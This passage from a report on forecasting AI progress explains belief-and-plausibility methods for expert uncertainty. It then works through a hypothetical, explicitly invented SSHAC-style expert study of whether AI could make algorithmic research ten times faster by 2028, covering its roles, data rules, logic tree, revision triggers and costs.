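Lohn, of CSET, questions whether experts should express their uncertainty about AI as a single probability. In his example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. *Belief* in rolling a star is the share of the evidence that supports it, 1/6. *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, 1 − 2/6 = 4/6. The difference between them, 3/6, measures ignorance.

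A single probability requires an assumption about the hidden sides, but belief and plausibility do not. If stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones, the chance of a star is 1/3. If each hidden side is equally likely to have a star or be blank, the chance is 1/6 + 3/6 × 1/2 = 5/12, or about 42%.

An expert answering a question about AI divides 100% among evidence for the event, evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn then calculates the event's probability by dividing the evidence for it by the sum of the evidence for and against it.

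| Expert | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 5% | 15% | 80% | 85% | 25% |

An ordinary survey would treat these experts as in perfect agreement, even though B thinks most of the relevant evidence is missing and would probably change the forecast a lot if it arrived. The intervals in the workshop on the first tenfold AI system served a similar purpose.

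Combining several experts' estimates is harder. Suppose one expert reports 15% and another 20%, based on independent evidence. If the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, the combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If the analyst treats them as evidence against the event, a standard formula called Dempster's rule gives 4.2%. Yager's rule instead treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. The result depends heavily on what the experts meant, so an analyst should ask them. For experts who have read the same papers, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average.

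There is no evidence that belief and plausibility are more accurate than probabilities. Lohn acknowledges that they may be less accurate, because analysts have more practice with probabilities, and says his main aim is to communicate risk better. Replacing probabilities altogether would also make forecasts harder to check, because a Brier score needs a probability. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability and to add two questions, about how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it. A SSHAC panel could ask both questions with almost no extra work and ignore the combination rules.

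## A worked study of automated AI research under the earthquake procedure

This study is hypothetical, and its weights and probabilities are invented. The question is how likely AI is to make research on better algorithms ten times as fast by the end of 2028. The design follows a Level 3 SSHAC study, in which teams of evaluators agree on a single logic tree, except where AI research moves too fast or is too secret for that procedure.

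### Who would take part

| Role | Who could fill it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A government body that tests AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | May watch the workshops but not comment on the weights |
| Evaluators | Two teams of five, one for capability trends and one for what limits research | No job, shares or contracts at an AI company |
| Proponents | The AI Futures Project for a fast speed-up, and an economist who expects computing power to prevent one | No part in setting weights |
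| Data providers | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with METR as an independent source | Present data without arguing for a forecast |
| Review panel | Five people who know AI, economics, forecasting or the SSHAC procedure | Same financial rules as the evaluators |

NRC recommends recording conflicts of interest rather than automatically disqualifying people who have them, and it prefers that no single organization dominate a team. A study of AI needs a stricter rule, because an evaluator with stock options could gain or lose a great deal from the result. Company employees would take part only as proponents or data providers. Evaluators would disclose their investments, funders, past forecasts and any bets on AI progress, and two people with the same main funder would count as members of the same organization. The rule would keep some of the best-informed people off the teams, but they could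 still present what they know at the workshops.

### What the companies would hand over

In November, OpenAI sorted its measurements of research acceleration into inputs (such as agent use and how researchers spend their time), process (such as research activity) and outputs (such as experiments and a combined capability score). The study could ask every company for figures in the same three categories and ask how it divides its chips among experiments, large training runs and customers. Measures of use are easy to misread. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday measures running time, not discoveries or better models.

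Toner and colleagues describe the information that companies release as patchy and voluntary, so the sponsor would need signed agreements before the study began. Four rules would cover secret data:

1. All the evaluators and at least three reviewers see a confidential item, or the teams don't use it.
2. A public table lists every item by type and states how heavily the teams relied on it.
3. Companies get five working days to check the draft for factual errors and trade secrets, in a copy without the weights.
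4. The teams publish the result with and without the confidential evidence.

The first rule protects the shared database that a SSHAC study depends on. The idea for the table comes from the central and eastern United States earthquake study, which also listed data that its team considered but did not use.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows why these rules matter. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR considered training computing power, hiring, data and algorithms, and concluded that changes in the growth of training computing power could not explain Anthropic's speed-up. The public version of the assessment omits the evidence for that conclusion, which the evaluators would need to judge whether computing power limits research.

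SSHAC teams also write what NRC calls a hazard input document, which lists every branch and weight for the analyst without the reasons for them. The AI study could publish this document even if some of the reasons had to stay secret, and anyone could then repeat the calculation with different weights.

### What each workshop would settle

The first workshop would settle the definition of the event and the list of data to collect. "Ten times as fast" could mean ten times the historical pace or ten times the pace without AI. Suppose research runs at 12 times its historical pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 11. AI's contribution is then 1 + 0.8 × 11 = 9.8, so the event has happened only under the historical definition. The illustration uses the pace without AI because the question is about AI's effect.

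The workshop would also have to choose how long the faster pace must last. If better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for a given result threefold in a year, research at ten times the pace would achieve the same cut in about five weeks. In three months it would cut the computing power needed about 16-fold, a change large enough to measure and hard to mistake for one lucky discovery.

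The second workshop would settle which branches belong in the tree. Proponents of opposing models would speak one after the other on the same question, and the evaluators would send them questions in advance.

At this point, proponents would have to put numbers on their vague positions. For example, they could choose an exponent *a* for labor in Cotra's model of research, which leaves 1 − *a* for computing power. The table gives the increase in labor that a tenfold increase in research would require for a given *a*.

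| Value of *a* | Same computing power | Four times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (labor matters more) | 22 times the labor | 14 times |
| 0.5 (equal) | 100 times | 25 times |
| 0.25 (computing power matters more) | 10,000 times | 156 times |

The branch where labor limits research could cover values of *a* above 0.5, and the branch where computing power limits it could cover the rest. The bottom row shows why a tenfold speed-up is unlikely on the computing branch, though still possible because companies keep buying chips.

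At the third workshop, held after the evaluators had set preliminary weights, participants would determine where the teams needed to do more work and whether the tree was missing a branch. The teams would then revise the tree and lock it before writing the report.

### Working the tree

The first of the tree's two questions is whether labor or computing power limits research, and the teams give labor a weight of 0.4 and computing power 0.6. The second is whether capability trends continue or slow, and the teams give each outcome a weight of 0.5.

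| What limits research | Capability trends | Weight | Chance of tenfold research by the end of 2028 | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | Continue | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 70% | 14% |
| Labor | Slow | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 30% | 6% |
| Computing power | Continue | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 25% | 7.5% |
| Computing power | Slow | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 5% | 1.5% |
| **Mean** | | | | **29%** |

The mean, 29%, is the study's probability for the event. The weighted median is 25%, since the 5% path has a weight of 0.3 and adding the 25% path brings the total to 0.6, past one half. The range of 5–70% shows how far the answer could move if the evaluators learned which path was right, and is not a confidence interval.

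The average chance is 50% on the labor branches and 15% on the computing branches, a gap of 35 points. Raising the labor weight from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.2 × 35 = 7 points and moves the mean to 36%. The average chance is 43% if trends continue and 15% if they slow, so raising the weight on continued trends from 0.5 to 0.7 instead adds 5.6 points and moves the mean to 35%. The two weights matter about equally, so a sponsor funding more research should choose whichever question is easier to answer.

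The mean also depends on the chances at the ends of the paths. If the teams raised the 25% to 45%, the mean would rise by 6 points, almost as much as with the change in the labor weight. Reviewers should question these four numbers as hard as the weights, because they least resemble anything anyone has measured.

Real SSHAC trees are much larger. NRC reports that the tree for PEGASOS, the first Swiss earthquake study, had 10²⁶ combinations of branches. A tree with four paths is easier to argue about, but each path represents a great many futures.

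### What evidence would move the weights

The cleanest test of the labor weight would be to change labor and keep computing power fixed. If a company doubles the useful work of its researchers and agents without adding chips for experiments, its algorithms should improve 68% faster if *a* is 0.75 but only 19% faster if it is 0.25. Companies normally change staff, chips and methods together, which makes this comparison impossible. But a company could make it possible by giving a random half of its teams a bigger budget for agents while leaving their chips for experiments unchanged.

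Suppose the result of such a trial is three times as likely if labor limits research as if it does not. The odds on the labor branch then rise from 0.4:0.6 to 1.2:0.6, a weight of 0.67, and the mean rises to 38%. METR's conclusion about the computing power Anthropic uses for training is much weaker evidence. It appears to favor the labor branch, but Anthropic could have moved chips from other uses to experiments without changing the growth of its training runs.

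Before weighing the trends, the evaluators would have to specify which trend they mean. 凤凰网 reproduces METR's figures for Anthropic's capability score, which grew by about 15 points a year until around October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterward. If growth returned to 15 points a year, it would be slower than in 2026 but would match the rate of earlier years.

The length of tasks that AI can complete is a possible alternative. By May 2026, AI could complete 3.1-hour tasks with 80% reliability. In April, Lifland's median estimate of the doubling time for task length was 4.5 months, according to AI Futures Project. At that pace, AI would be able to complete tasks of about nine working weeks by the end of 2028. At half that pace, it would be able to complete tasks of just under one working week. The teams could draw the line between "continue" and "slow" at a doubling time of six months.

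Todd provides evidence for continuation. In March 2025 he argued that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to think, and better scaffolding for agents. In October 2026 he found that all four were still working. Evaluators could ask for evidence on each driver separately. If the recent speed-up came mostly from a one-time change in training, as nostalgebraist suspects, that would favor the slower branch.

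### What the tree leaves out

The most obvious omission is a deliberate slowdown. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If a slowdown has a 20% chance and would cut the chance of tenfold research to 5%, the overall probability falls from 29% to 0.8 × 29% + 0.2 × 5% = 24%. The study should publish both numbers, because a government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs the 29% figure, which assumes there isn't one.

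The tree also separates labor from computing power, although AI labor runs on chips. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. If a company is short of chips, every agent it adds leaves less computing power for experiments, so a research team that looks short of labor may be short of chips instead. A larger tree would need a branch for this dependence.

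A third simplification is that continued trends get the same weight on both branches. The weight should probably be higher if labor limits research, because AI would then be relieving the main bottleneck. With weights of 0.7 on the labor branch and 0.37 on the computing branch, the overall weight is still 0.5, and the mean rises only to 31%. Adding this dependence could wait for a later version, but adding a slowdown could not. The tree also has no branch for a war that cuts off the supply of chips, or for a new method that makes experiments much cheaper.

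### Adding private estimates and scored questions

The study could borrow anonymous first estimates from the Delphi method. After the second workshop, each evaluator would privately send the analyst estimates of the numbers their team is responsible for. The analyst would then show the team the spread of estimates, without names, before the team discussed them. The final report could publish the private estimates under pseudonyms so that readers could see disagreements that a single agreed tree would leave out.

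This would depart from usual SSHAC practice. Evaluators normally put their names to their views, but here they would do so only for the final tree. They also avoid writing up preliminary models in detail, so the private estimates should be just numbers with a line or two of reasons.

The hardest rule to keep is that evaluators should not see the answer early. Earthquake analysts hide it by dividing all their results by a base case. The AI study could do the same, reporting that the labor branches give 1.7 times the base-case probability and the computing branches 0.5 times. But with only four paths, anyone who knows all the inputs can work out the mean in a minute. The study could reduce this problem by having one team set the weight on trends and the other set everything else, so that nobody has all the inputs until the third workshop.

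The study could borrow about a dozen tournament questions that resolve within three to six months. The evaluators would estimate how likely each outcome is on each branch, and the study would use the results to score the branches instead of the people. Suppose the question is whether agents will complete 60% of a fixed set of research tasks by June 2027, and the teams put the chance at 80% if trends continue and 30% if they slow. If agents succeed, the weight on continuation rises from 0.5 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73, and the probability of tenfold research rises to 35%. If they fail, the weight drops to 0.22 and the probability to 21%.

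The NRC already wants evaluators to test models against observations where possible, so scoring the branches fits the procedure. But evaluators must justify every weight, so they can't let the scores set the weights automatically. A reasonable compromise is to treat the weight calculated from the scores as the default and require written reasons for departing from it.

Outside forecasters could also answer the main question, with their answers sealed until the teams lock the tree. If they said 10% and the teams said 29%, the final report would have to discuss the gap.

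### Refining, revising or replacing

NRC describes a hazard study as a snapshot of what was known at the time. The Level 1 check on an old study has five possible outcomes:

- *Replace* the whole study, at Level 3 or 4.
- *Revise* the parts that new information affects, at Level 2 or 3.
- *Refine* a regional study by adding details about one site, also at Level 2 or 3.
- *Correct* a nontechnical error in the documents, which requires no expert process.
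- Make no change.

The AI equivalent of refining is adapting an industry-wide study to one company. A site can be more dangerous than its region's average, but one company cannot be more likely to reach tenfold research than the whole industry if the event is that *any* company reaches it. If the company's private data gave 35% when the industry study gave 29%, the industry study would need revising too.

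The choice between outcomes depends on six factors, which carry over to AI fairly well. The thresholds in the right-hand column are suggestions.

| NRC's factor | Trigger in the AI study |
|---|---|
| New data, models or methods | An independent measurement of research speed, or a much more capable model |
| Changes in the inputs | A weight would move by more than 0.1 |
| Change in the mean result | The probability would move by 5 points or more |
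| Change in the technical reasons | The main reason for a weight no longer holds |
| Comparison with the plant's design | The probability crosses a level at which the sponsor has promised to act |
| Comparison with safety goals | The estimated harm exceeds a limit the sponsor has set |

The fourth factor matters because changes can cancel out. If the labor weight rose to 0.5 and the weight on continued trends fell to 0.38, the mean would still be 29%, but the reasons for it would be quite different. Similarly, the dates in the AI Futures Project's August update barely moved, but Lifland and colleagues felt more confident because they had better methods and evidence. The April update involved the first three factors, since a new version of METR's measurements and results for three new models changed both the inputs and the dates.

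US Energy Department sites must check their hazard studies at least once every ten years. In AI, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was able to collect revised forecasts from several people only 13 days after METR's report on Anthropic. The study would therefore need a standing team under contract:

1. Within three days of a possible trigger, the project manager and the chair of the review panel decide whether it is on the agreed list.
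2. Within two weeks, two evaluators rerun the tree with the new evidence, and two reviewers check their plan and their result.
3. If a threshold is crossed, the full teams meet for a day and publish a revision within five weeks of the trigger.
4. If the event fits no branch, or most of the weights need to change, the sponsor commissions a replacement and marks the old number as out of date.

The teams should fix the list of triggers before they know the news, or the sponsor could order updates only when it expected to like the result. They should also measure changes from the last full revision. Otherwise, three changes of 4 points in the same direction would never trigger a new revision. They should count each piece of evidence only once. The forecasters who changed their minds in November were largely reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report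 itself.

The deadline creates a problem that earthquake studies don't have. If the 29% is spread evenly over the two years from January 2027, the probability should fall to 23% after six months in which nothing happens, but if nearly all of the chance is in late 2028, it should hardly fall. The teams should therefore publish how the probability is spread over time, so that readers don't mistake a drop due only to the passage of time for a response to new evidence.

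### Time and staff

| | Full version | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Closest SSHAC level | 3 | 2, with one workshop added |
| Evaluators | 10, for 60 days each | 5, for 15 days each |
| Reviewers | 5, for 30 days each | 3, for 8 days each |
| Manager, analyst and database staff | 240 days | 30 days |
| Outside experts | 20, for 5 days each | 10, for 1 day each |
| Total work | 1,090 days | 139 days |
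| Cost at $2,000 a day | $2.2 million | $280,000 |
| Duration | 12 months | 10 weeks |

These are rough guesses. The full version assumes three workshops and four working meetings of four days each, which take up 28 of an evaluator's 60 days, leaving 32 for reading and writing. If the reading and writing took twice as long, the total would rise by almost 30%. Both versions assume that the companies have already signed the data agreements, and neither includes travel. Each two-week check would add about 12 days of work, or $24,000.

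In the reduced version, a single team would interview most proponents individually instead of hearing them debate. NRC requires a Level 2 team to document these conversations and get the experts' written agreement that the record is accurate. The added workshop would bring together the strongest proponents on each side, because the tree has to represent their disagreement. The private estimates and scored questions need few resources and could stay.

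A full study that began in January 2027 would finish halfway through the forecast period, and its early evidence would be a year old by then. The reduced version could produce results in March. For a deadline as close as 2028, the sponsor should start with the reduced version and pay for the full one only if it wants to reuse the tree for later dates.
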